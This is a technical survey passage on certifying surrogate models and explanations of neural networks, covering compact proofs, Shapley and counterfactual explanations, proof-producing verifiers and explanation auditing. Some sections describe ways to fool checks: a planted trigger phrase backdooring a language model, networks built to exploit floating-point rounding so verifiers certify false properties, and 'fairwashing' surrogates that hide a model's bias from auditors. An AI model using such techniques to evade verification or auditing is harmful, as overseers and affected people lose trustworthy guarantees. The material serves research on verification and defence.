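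An incomplete explanation also gives a proof, but a weaker one. Suppose we understand the first neuron and know only that the second outputs a value between 0 and 1. For each input, we must assume the worst value in that range. We can still prove class 0 wherever the sum is at most 0.75, because the second neuron can only lower the score. Everywhere else, the worst value could give the wrong class. The proof therefore guarantees that the network follows the rule on 28% of the square, although it does so everywhere.

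Gross, Agrawal and colleagues apply this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) to small transformers trained to find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The program "return the largest number" is always correct, so a network's accuracy equals its rate of agreement with that program. A proven lower bound on accuracy therefore gives an upper bound on how often the two disagree over uniformly distributed inputs, with no sampling error.

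They trained 151 such networks and found that all of them used nearly the same method. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so the largest dominates, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. They turned this explanation into proofs that use it to different degrees:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) | Numbers left unexplained |
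|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof, named for how the computation it requires grows with the number of possible tokens, shows that right answers on certain simple sequences guarantee right answers on mixed ones. To cover (5, 9, 40, 12), for example, it is enough to check sequences that end in 12, have 40 as their largest number, and contain at most one other number, either 5 or 9. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than one that runs every input. The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that larger numbers receive more attention whatever the last number is, so many smaller numbers can be handled together using a worst case.

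#### Length and tightness

Gross and colleagues propose judging an explanation by the length of the proof it allows and the tightness of the accuracy bound that the proof establishes. Both measures are needed, because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation, and a proof that accuracy is at least 0% can be as short as we like. An explanation that makes the proof much shorter while keeping the bound high must capture something true about the network.

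The last column of the table is the paper's measure of how much the explanation leaves out. It counts the numbers we would still have to look up in the network to describe its behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers to look up.

Some sub-cubic proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. Among networks with the same type of proof, those whose attention came closer to this assumption tended to have tighter bounds. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

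*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a comparison of ways to judge mechanistic explanations, praises the method for directly rewarding accuracy and simplicity. But the bound also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. The proofs in the table's last two rows require about the same amount of computation and leave about the same amount unexplained, yet the averaging step doubles the proven accuracy. Without that step, the proof finds the worst case for two parts of the network separately, so the same token can have different values in each. A low bound may therefore reflect a crude proof rather than a poor explanation.

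Sampling takes far less computation than a proof if we only want to know how often the network and the program agree. If the two agree on 300 random inputs, we can claim with 95% confidence that they agree at least 99% of the time, which is a higher figure than the cubic proof gives. However, the proof's figure is certain, and the proof also tests whether the explanation of how the network works is good enough to support a guarantee.

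#### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle to certifying larger networks is the parts that nobody can explain. If ten components each add an error of 0.1 in an unpredictable direction, the errors usually partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3, but a proof without information about their directions has to allow for a total of 1. In a deeper network, later components can also amplify earlier errors.

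Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. Simplifying the product of several matrices as a whole caused only a small error, but simplifying each matrix separately made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of bounding the worst ones, which might work for larger networks but would replace the proof with a heuristic.

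## Does an explanation of a certified surrogate hold for the network?

A certificate relates the surrogate's outputs to the network's. People usually want the surrogate for something more specific, such as finding out why the network refused a loan and what would have changed its decision. An answer computed from the surrogate is sure to hold for the network only if the certificate covers every output that the answer depends on. This requirement varies with the kind of explanation:

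| Explanation | What it contains | What the two models must share |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | A minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class | The class of every input the guarantee covers |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that gives a different class | The class of every input the search considers |
| Shapley values | Each feature's share of the prediction | Close scores on every input in the calculation |
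| Gradient | How steeply the score rises with each feature | Close slopes, which close scores don't ensure |

### Guarantees and counterfactuals

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, call a set *S* of features sufficient for an input *x* if the class stays the same whenever those features keep their values and the others vary within a given region. With the region as the domain *D*, the condition is

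$$\forall x'\in D \text{ with } x'_S=x_S:\; \operatorname{class}(f(x'))=\operatorname{class}(f(x)).$$

The set is minimal if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee. Both conditions depend only on the classes the model assigns to inputs in *D*, so if *f* and *g* are top-1 equivalent on *D*, they have the same abductive explanations.

On the corner boxes of radius 0.2, explaining either the toy tree or the toy network always requires both features, because moving either feature to the opposite end of its range changes the class. The explanations can differ if the free features can leave the boxes. For example, if each free feature of the input (0.85, 0.05) can move by up to 0.4 within the square, *x*₁ = 0.85 is enough to guarantee class 1 for the tree, since *x*₂ never reaches 0.5. But the network's score at (0.85, 0.45) is 0.2, which means class 0, so the tree's explanation doesn't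 hold for the network even though the input is in the certified domain.

The same argument applies to counterfactuals. Top-1 equivalent models assign the same class to every input in *D*, so the nearest input in *D* with a different class is the same for both. If the search leaves *D*, it can return a counterfactual that fails on the network. At (0.2, 0.2) both toy models give class 0, and the tree's counterfactual is to raise *x*₁ to 0.5. The network still gives class 0 there, so a loan applicant who followed this advice would be refused again. If the search stays within the boxes, the counterfactual for both models is to raise one feature to 0.8. This works, but it is an increase of 0.6, when just over 0.35 would be enough for the network.

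Anyone who can query the network can check whether a counterfactual produces the intended output, but one query can't show that it is the nearest counterfactual. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, links a surrogate tree to its black box to measure the fidelity of the tree's contrastive rules.

#### One-way guarantees

Bassan and colleagues use a surrogate that need not be equivalent to the network. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the resulting error, so the smaller network outputs a range that contains the original's score. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, but the set may not be minimal.

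Suppose a simplified version of the toy network replaces the second neuron's output with the range 0 to 0.1, in the region where *x*₁ is at least 0.9 and *x*₂ is at most 0.1. With *x*₁ fixed at 1, the score is at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which proves class 1. With no feature fixed, the lower bound drops to 0.2, which is not enough to prove it. The simplified model's explanation of the input (1, 0) is therefore *x*₁, although the original network needs no feature fixed because it gives class 1 throughout the region. Bassan and colleagues shrink such explanations by gradually restoring neurons until the explanation is minimal for the original network.

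#### Explaining the network directly

A solver can also compute these explanations on the network itself. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) describe the standard procedure, which frees one feature at a time and keeps it free if the solver proves that the class can't change. If the solver runs out of time, the procedure adds the feature to the explanation, even though it may be irrelevant. For one handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the resulting explanation covered much of the image. De Palma and colleagues instead list the features on which the solver ran out of time as "unknown", separately from those for which it found an input that changes the class. In the same example, the features with such an input were few and pointed to a recognizable change in the digit.

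This avoids the surrogate but needs many solver queries for every input. A certified tree needs no further solver queries once it has been certified. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient then only requires examining the leaves that overlap the region.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value measures how much the prediction changes when we reveal a feature's value, averaged over every order in which we could reveal the features. Let *v*_f(*S*) be the average score of *f* when we keep the features in *S* and replace the others with substitute values. The Shapley value of feature *i* is a weighted average of the changes *v*_f(*S* ∪ *i*) − *v*_f(*S*), with weights *w*_S that add up to 1.

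If the models are epsilon-equivalent on a domain that contains all the inputs used, *v*_f(*S*) and *v*_g(*S*) differ by at most ε for every *S*. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(g)&=\sum_S w_S\bigl[v_f(S\cup i)-v_f(S)\bigr]-\sum_S w_S\bigl[v_g(S\cup i)-v_g(S)\bigr]\\
&=\sum_S w_S\bigl[(v_f-v_g)(S\cup i)-(v_f-v_g)(S)\bigr],\\
|\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(g)|&\le\sum_S w_S\,(\varepsilon+\varepsilon)=2\varepsilon.
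\end{aligned}$$

The toy network *N* and its variant *N*′ differ by at most 0.1 on the square, so their Shapley values differ by at most 0.2. At (1, 1), with 0 as the substitute for both features, each feature's Shapley value is −0.25 for *N* and −0.2 for *N*′.

For the tree we have to explain the class, as a number that is 0 or 1. Top-1 equivalence then makes the Shapley values identical, again provided that all the inputs used are in the domain. This condition is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the certified domain is the four corners and we explain (1, 0) using the average of the corners, (0.5, 0.5), for the substitute values:

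| Known features | Input used | Tree's class | Network's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₁ | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

*x*₂ gets a Shapley value of 1 for the tree and 0 for the network, while *x*₁ gets 0 for both. The models agree on every corner, but three of the four inputs in the calculation aren't corners.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, bound the error when only some of the inputs leave the domain. If a share *q* of the inputs behind *v*(*S*) are in the domain, and scores lie between −*B* and *B*, the two models' averages differ by at most

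$$q\,\varepsilon+2B(1-q).$$

With ε = 0.01, *B* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the bound is 0.209, of which 0.2 comes from the 10% of inputs outside the domain.

### Gradients

Close scores don't imply close gradients. If we add 0.001 · sin(1,000,000 *x*₁) to the toy network's score, the score changes by at most 0.001, but its slope in *x*₁ changes by up to 1,000. A ReLU network can do the same with a zigzag. A faster oscillation can change the slope by as much as we like while the score still changes by at most 0.001.

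A surrogate that matches the network's classes can also have different slopes from the network. In the certified box around (1, 0), the tree's output is constant, so its slope is 0. The network's slope in each feature is 1 where the features sum to less than 1 and −1 where they sum to more.

Exact equality of the scores fixes the gradient only in the interior of a domain, where we can move a little in every direction. Suppose all realistic inputs lie on the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0.9. Adding 100(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.9) to the score leaves it unchanged on that line, but raises both slopes from 1 to 101. Lin and colleagues cite work in which researchers used this freedom to make networks produce gradient explanations that the researchers had chosen. One defence is to measure slopes only along directions in which the data vary. In the example, this direction is along the line, where the added term stays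 at zero.

If two models are epsilon-equivalent, their average slopes over an interval of length *h* whose two ends are in the domain differ by at most 2ε/*h*. For ε = 0.001 and *h* = 0.1, that is 0.02. The certificate gives no such bound for slopes at a point, so it can support an explainer that compares scores at inputs a fixed distance apart, but not one that takes derivatives.

### Artificial inputs and statistical guarantees

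A PAC guarantee bounds disagreement on inputs from one distribution, but many explainers create inputs that this distribution would never produce. LIME deletes words at random, and common versions of Shapley values combine one person's income with another's age. If the data contain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), a surrogate that always gives class 1 agrees with the toy network on both. Mixing their features produces (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the network gives class 0 but the surrogate still gives class 1.

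People can exploit this gap. Lin and colleagues cite demonstrations in which researchers modified models to hide their use of a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP. For example, a lender could use a network that relies on race for realistic applicants and ignores it for implausible ones.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that in engineering simulations, where many quantities depend on each other, explanations of a surrogate often reflect its extrapolation errors instead of the physics.

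One remedy is to replace missing features only with values that are realistic given the known ones. Lin and colleagues prove that, with this method, models with equal scores on all realistic inputs get equal attributions. However, estimating which values are realistic is difficult and error-prone.

Another remedy is to test whether the models agree on the artificial inputs, drawn in the proportions that the Shapley formula uses. If the models' classes differ on at most a share η of the inputs used for a feature, that feature's Shapley value for the class differs between them by at most 2η, by the same derivation as before. For example, 1% disagreement allows a difference of at most 0.02. But this test certifies the explanation of only one input, so each new applicant needs another test.

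### A bound for graph networks

The same reasoning applies to explanations of graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from their own features and those of their neighbours. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) trains a linear surrogate to imitate such a network's outputs on a graph, then uses the surrogate to find which nodes influenced a prediction. The explanation is a list of weights, one per node.

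They call an explanation faithful if applying these weights to the graph barely changes the prediction, both on the original graph and on copies with slightly altered features. The unfaithfulness *U* is the average change. If the distillation error, the distance between the two models' outputs, is at most α, their theorem gives

$$U_f\le\gamma\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2+2\alpha.$$

Δ is the change the explanation makes to the node's connections, and γ depends on the surrogate's weights, the features and the noise. The first term bounds the explanation's unfaithfulness to the surrogate. The proof goes from the network to the surrogate on the full graph, then to the surrogate on the weighted graph, and back to the network. The first and last steps each add α to the bound.

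The last step requires the surrogate to be accurate on the weighted graph and on every altered copy. Pereira and colleagues trained the surrogate on the original graph and report its agreement with the network only on that graph. The agreement ranged from 86.6% to 99.9% across eight datasets for the most common type of network. These percentages are the rates at which the predicted classes match, not values of α, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for the published explanations.

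On the dataset with 86.6% agreement, their explanations recovered about 95% of the nodes in the planted patterns that count as correct explanations, more than any of the three rival methods. But Pereira and colleagues found that a simple formula based only on the graph's connections recovered 98.1%. The formula never queries the network, so a high score on this benchmark can't establish that an explanation is faithful to the network.

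### Equal behaviour and different mechanisms

Even exact equality on every input leaves open how the network computes its output. Since ReLU(*z*) = *z* + ReLU(−*z*), we can rewrite the toy network as

$$1.5-s+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s),$$

where *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, and an extra neuron that is always on can supply the term −*s*. The scores are the same everywhere, so all the explanations above are too. But "the second neuron turns on when the sum exceeds 1" is true of the original and false of the rewritten version, where the corresponding neuron turns on when the sum is below 1.

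*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies larger differences of this kind. The test task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One can sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or count how often each number appears. Sun and Toneva designed four sorting algorithms and two counting algorithms, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate.

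They call two models interpretively equivalent if the models share an algorithm, and they test for this without having to say what the algorithm is. Their test makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks whether a model's internal values are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. This should happen about half the time if the two models share an algorithm, giving a score near 1, and almost always if they don't, giving a score near 0.

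Models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting scored 0.01 against counting. Sun and Toneva also tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This matches earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

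The 600 transformers aren't exactly equivalent, because each may be wrong on up to 4% of lists. But sorting and counting without errors give the same answer on every list, so no certificate about outputs could distinguish them. Sun and Toneva's test needs access to internal values, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a decision tree, which has no comparable layers. They also cite a finding that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits, so there may be no single correct account of the mechanism for a surrogate to match.

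For many purposes, it matters little if two networks compute their outputs differently. A loan applicant who asks which facts settled the decision, or what would change it, is asking about behaviour. If two networks agree on every possible applicant, any correct answer for one is correct for the other, even if one computes its output by sorting and the other by counting.

The mechanism matters to someone who plans to alter the network. If we delete the neuron with weight −2, the original toy network outputs class 0 at (0, 0) and class 1 at (1, 1). Deleting the corresponding neuron from the rewritten version gives the opposite classes. The mechanism also matters for inputs outside the certified domain, where it may be the only basis for predicting the network's output.

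### Faithful to the network, wrong about the task

A surrogate can match the network closely and still predict real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained linear surrogates to imitate networks that predict quantities, and compared them with linear models trained directly on the true values. He measured fit by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

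On medical insurance cost data, the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an *R*² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67. The surrogate had missed the part of the network's behaviour that made the network better than a linear model. In a second test, the network had learned the curve *x* sin *x*, and the linear surrogate scored about zero against both the network and the true values.

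Some shortfall is expected, because the directly trained model is the best linear fit to the true costs it was trained on. But the size of the gap on the insurance data is puzzling. If both linear models were least-squares fits on the same data, then given their scores, a linear correction could raise the network's *R*² from 0.87 to about 0.98. That seems unlikely, so the surrogate may not have been the best linear fit to the network, or the models may have been fitted and scored on different data.

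A third experiment used California housing data. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes and also tested them on the extremes:

| Income group | *R*² between surrogate and network | Surrogate's prediction error minus the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | −0.086 |

The surrogate matched the network equally well in the middle and top groups, but its predictions were worse than the network's in one group and better in the other. Fidelity therefore did not indicate which model to trust.

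A strict certificate would close much of this gap. If the models' outputs differ by less than ε on every input, their typical (root-mean-square) errors also differ by less than ε. An *R*² of 0.92 is a far weaker guarantee, since it allows a typical difference of 28% of the standard deviation of the network's predictions. But even a perfect surrogate copies the network's mistakes. If it shows that smoking adds $20,000 to the predicted cost, the true effect may still be different.

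### Certifying explanations separately

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) argues that no check on predictions can establish that a model's explanations are sound. The proof adds an input *v* that is zero in all the certification data. One model ignores *v*, while the other adds *W* · *v* to the score. The two models make identical predictions on the certification data, with the same accuracy and confidence. But their gradients with respect to *v* differ by *W*, and their predictions can differ when *v* is nonzero. In a numerical check with nonzero *v*, the first model's accuracy was 82% and the second's was 41%.

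The input *v* could be a sensor that is normally silent or a trigger phrase that an attacker has planted. Shakhovska and colleagues planted such a phrase while training a language model to predict which messages people would forward widely. On clean data, the usual check on the model's predictions looked the same as for an untampered model, but adding the phrase produced the attacker's chosen answer up to 99% of the time.

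The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It covers checks that use only predictions on the certification distribution, as a PAC guarantee does. A solver's certificate covers every input in a domain, which can include inputs with *v* = 1. Suppose we add *v* to the toy network as an extra input, with *W* = 1. The toy tree still matches the network on the four corners when *v* = 0. If the domain also includes *v* = 1, the solver finds a counterexample at (0, 0) with *v* = 1, where the network's score is 1 and the tree gives class 0.

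Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certification against such failures requires access to the model's internals. This is true if the certifier sees only sampled predictions. But a certifier who can choose queries could set *v* to 1 and see the difference, though finding an unknown trigger phrase this way may be hopeless.

They propose certifying explanations with separate measurements. One tests whether an explanation reflects what the model computed, for example by deleting the features it ranks highest and seeing whether the prediction changes. Another measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and uses a sample of nearby inputs to set a statistical upper limit on that change. In their study of 30,066 Telegram messages, cutting the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 raised the distance between the model's feature weights and a reference from 0.13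 to 0.33, but the check on predictions still passed.

The most direct way to test whether a surrogate's explanation holds for the network is to compute the same explanation on both models for a sample of inputs and compare the results. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a surrogate graph network, measuring agreement on predictions and on explanations separately. It concludes that the surrogate "preserves the reasoning logic" of the original. Matching explanations support only the weaker conclusion that the two models respond to the same parts of the sampled graphs, because two networks that work differently, such as one that sorts and one that counts, could pass the same test.

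## Who can check the certificate, and what can it miss?

Few people who rely on a certificate can redo the work behind it. A regulator may receive the network's weights but have nobody who can run a solver, and a loan applicant usually sees only a decision and an explanation. Both need evidence that is easier to check than to produce, and they need to know what it leaves out.

To certify a surrogate with a solver, someone exports the network's weights, encodes the network, the surrogate and the domain as constraints, and runs the solver on them. Each step rests on an assumption:

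| Step | Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Export | The exported weights are the ones in use | Compare digital fingerprints of the two files |
| Encoding | The constraints describe the right models and domain | Test the encoding on inputs with known answers |
| Arithmetic | Rounding never changes the class | Require a margin, or use a network of whole numbers |
| Solving | The solver has no bug | Have the solver write a proof that another program checks |

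Encoding errors are easy to miss because they can make a false claim provable. Suppose we want to certify a tree on the corner boxes of radius 0.2, where each coordinate lies between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1. If someone types "and" instead of "or", the domain is empty because no number lies in both ranges. The solver then correctly reports that there is no counterexample, whatever the tree. A quick precaution is to check that the solver can find one input in the domain before using it to search for a counterexample.

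### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits, and solvers usually ignore the resulting rounding. At the input (0.75, 10⁻¹⁷), the exact sum is slightly above 0.75, so the toy network gives class 1. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, the sum rounds to 0.75, the score is exactly 0.25, and the network gives class 0. The toy tree gives class 1, so it matches the network in exact arithmetic but not the network as it runs in double precision.

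*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a search method that finds inputs on which a network violates a property that a verifier has reported as proved.

On the corner boxes of radius 0.2, ordinary rounding is harmless, because the toy network's score is always at least 0.05 away from 0.25. But someone who designs a network to deceive can make the rounding error as large as they like. Suppose three neurons always output 1, and another neuron adds these outputs with weights 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶. The exact sum, *t*, is 1. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. Now change the toy network's score to

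$$N(x_1,x_2)+1-t.$$

In exact arithmetic this is still *N*, so every certificate for *N* applies. On hardware that adds from left to right, the score is *N* + 1, which is never below 0.5, so every input gets class 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled every verifier they tested, using adversarial networks that detect the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic and behave accordingly. They argue that a useful guarantee must bound the deployed system's actual output, whose rounding may vary from run to run, and that this takes much more computation than bounding the output under exact arithmetic. Moving unchanged weights to different hardware can therefore invalidate a certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one later paper on this problem.

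### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running both models, but an "unsatisfiable" result can't be checked that way, and the solver may be wrong. Yang, Tan and colleagues note in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) that tools in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly reached incorrect conclusions.

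A solver can write a proof as it searches, and a much simpler program, the checker, can then go through the proof line by line. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proof writing to the verifier Marabou. Marabou's proofs are trees. Each internal node splits the problem according to whether some neuron is on or off, and each leaf shows that the remaining linear constraints contradict each other.

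The toy network has a proof with two leaves for the box around (1, 0), where *x*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1 and *x*₂ between 0 and 0.2. As before, a counterexample there would need a score of 0.25 or less. The first neuron is always on. If the second is off, the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

$$x_1+x_2\le 0.75,\qquad -x_1\le -0.8,\qquad -x_2\le 0.$$

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.05, which is false. If the second neuron is on, the score is 1.5 − *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the constraints include

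$$-x_1-x_2\le -1.25,\qquad x_1\le 1,\qquad x_2\le 0.2.$$

These also add up to 0 ≤ −0.05. The proof consists of the split and, for each leaf, the number to multiply each inequality by before adding them. Here every multiplier is 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities contradict each other.

The checker confirms that each split covers both states of a neuron, that any derived bounds are valid, and that each leaf's sum is a contradiction. It does not search, and its arithmetic is more stable because it needs no division.

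Isac and colleagues tried this on 180 queries about collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Marabou returned "unsatisfiable" on 113 of them. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than the original search. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check. Every leaf passed for 97 of the 113 queries. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic confirmed each of the 77 failed leaves in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions were correct despite the flaws in its proofs.

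The 5.7% probably understates the full overhead, because Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs. They left on the preprocessing step, which simplifies the problem before the search starts, but the proof doesn't cover that step, so a bug there would go unnoticed. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still restricts proof production to a subset of the tool's features.

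Proofs can also become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Some growth is probably unavoidable, because proving equivalence is coNP-complete. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about shrinking the proofs. Isac and colleagues also suggested using the multipliers during the search to rule out regions similar to those already refuted, and *PICID* (2025) develops this idea.

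The checker may have bugs too. Isac and colleagues simply trusted theirs, which is reasonable for a short program. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves the underlying version of Farkas' lemma in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no fully verified checker existed for conventional network verifiers, but they cite a 2023 paper for this.

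### Certified answers for binarized networks

Binarized networks allow a more complete chain of verification because they compute with whole numbers, without rounding. Yang and colleagues built a solver, a proof format and a checker for these networks, and verified the checker down to its machine code.

Suppose a neuron turns on when at least two of the conditions "*x*₁ is 1", "*x*₂ is 0" and "*x*₃ is 1" hold, and the solver has established that the neuron is off. If *x*₃ is 1, neither of the other conditions holds, so *x*₁ must be 0. The solver records the conclusion "*x*₁ and *x*₃ are not both 1", and the checker confirms it by counting. Older methods translate each neuron into many small logical clauses, which makes both the problem and the proof much larger.

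Yang and colleagues tested robustness, meaning whether changing a few input bits can change the output. On the 125 queries where the answer is no, they compared their tools with two earlier combinations of solver and checker:

| Solver | Queries solved | Queries solved and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' solver | 125 | 124 |
| RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |

Solving took 16 seconds on average, and solving plus checking took 60, with the one unfinished query counted as 1,000 seconds. Checking therefore took longer than solving, unlike in the Marabou experiments.

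During development, the proofs exposed a bug in the solver. It sometimes replaced a neuron's conditions with their opposites but kept monitoring the old ones, which led to false conclusions. Yang and colleagues say that this bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

They also certified approximate counts of the inputs that break a property. The counter adds random constraints that each remove about half of these inputs, until few enough remain to list, and then scales their number back up. Under their settings, the count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with 80% confidence. They obtained fully checked counts for 827 of 960 queries, compared with 41 for the earlier method. The counter finished 868 when it didn't have to produce certificates.

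None of these queries compared a network with a surrogate. But a decision tree over yes-or-no answers is also a logical formula, so the same tools could probably search for disagreements or count them. The 20-answer neuron and its faulty surrogate from earlier disagree on 17.6% of inputs, so a count accurate to within a factor of 1.8 could give any figure from 9.8% to 31.7%. An approximate count is much less precise than the exact count from a decision diagram, but it remains possible for networks whose diagrams are too large to build.

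### Surrogates that flatter the network

The owner of a network may prefer a surrogate that makes the network look better than it is. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title word for promoting the false impression that a model is fair, and showed how to do it systematically.

They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for short rule lists that minimize

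$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K,$$

where *K* is the number of rules, λ penalizes long lists, and β sets how much fairness counts. From the results they picked the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the original model, a random forest (a large ensemble of decision trees).

| Task | Fidelity of the rule list | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness |
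|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Predicting reoffending | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second in the income model and last in the rule list. The search was even more successful at explaining single decisions. With β at 0.9, for each rejected woman it considered in the income data, it found a rule list that matched the model's decision and had no measured unfairness.

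Simple arithmetic shows why high fidelity offers little protection. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share η₀ of one group and η₁ of the other, each group's rate can differ between the models by at most that share, so

$$|\text{gap}(f)-\text{gap}(g)|\le\eta_0+\eta_1.$$

For two groups of equal size, the right-hand side is twice the overall disagreement. Disagreement on only 3.6% of people could therefore reduce the gap from 0.13 to 0.058, if the disagreements fall where they shrink the gap most. If one group makes up 5% of the population, 1% overall disagreement could change the gap by 20 percentage points. Top-1 equivalence would give the network and the surrogate identical gaps for any population within the domain.

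In the 2019 experiments, fidelity was slightly lower on people the surrogate hadn't been fitted to, which suggested a way to detect the manipulation. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets with several kinds of model, including neural networks. Linear surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness kept fidelities above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. The credit default result is less impressive because those models' unfairness gaps were only one to four percentage points to begin with.

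The manipulated surrogates fitted new people about as well as the people they were built for, and they also fitted other models trained for the same task. An auditor therefore can't rely on a drop in fidelity to reveal the manipulation. Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. If the range is wide, the fairness of any one surrogate is weak evidence that the network is fair. An auditor who can see enough of the network's decisions can also compare the groups' rates without a surrogate.

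Even with an equivalent surrogate, an owner can make a network look better than it is by choosing which true explanations to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant "you would have received the loan if your income were twice as high" and leave out that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. Both statements could be true of the network and of an equivalent tree. An applicant who receives only the first statement can't look for the second, as they could if they had the whole tree.

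### How many decisions does an auditor need?

Suppose rejected applicants pool their decisions and explanations and look for inconsistencies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data they would need. In their model, an explanation of an input *x* consists of a region *R* around *x* and a simple classifier *g* that is supposed to match the network *f* there. Its error is the share of people in the region for whom *g* is wrong:

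$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[g(x')\ne f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R\bigr],$$

where μ is the distribution of the population. The auditor wants to estimate how many people receive an explanation whose error exceeds some threshold. They see the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people, but can't choose the inputs.

The most important quantity is the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation covers. If an explanation covers one applicant in 10,000, we need about 300,000 decisions to find 30 other people it applies to. Even if the explanation agrees with all 30 decisions, we can only rule out an error rate above 10% at 95% confidence.

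Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no cleverer use of the data avoids this problem. For any auditing method, there are a network and an explainer with locality λ on which the method gives an inaccurate estimate with probability at least 1/3 if the sample is no larger than

$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}.$$

Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, both of which must be small, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. For small ε, the required sample therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The paper also gives a method whose sample size grows as 1/λ, so the dependence on locality is nearly exact.

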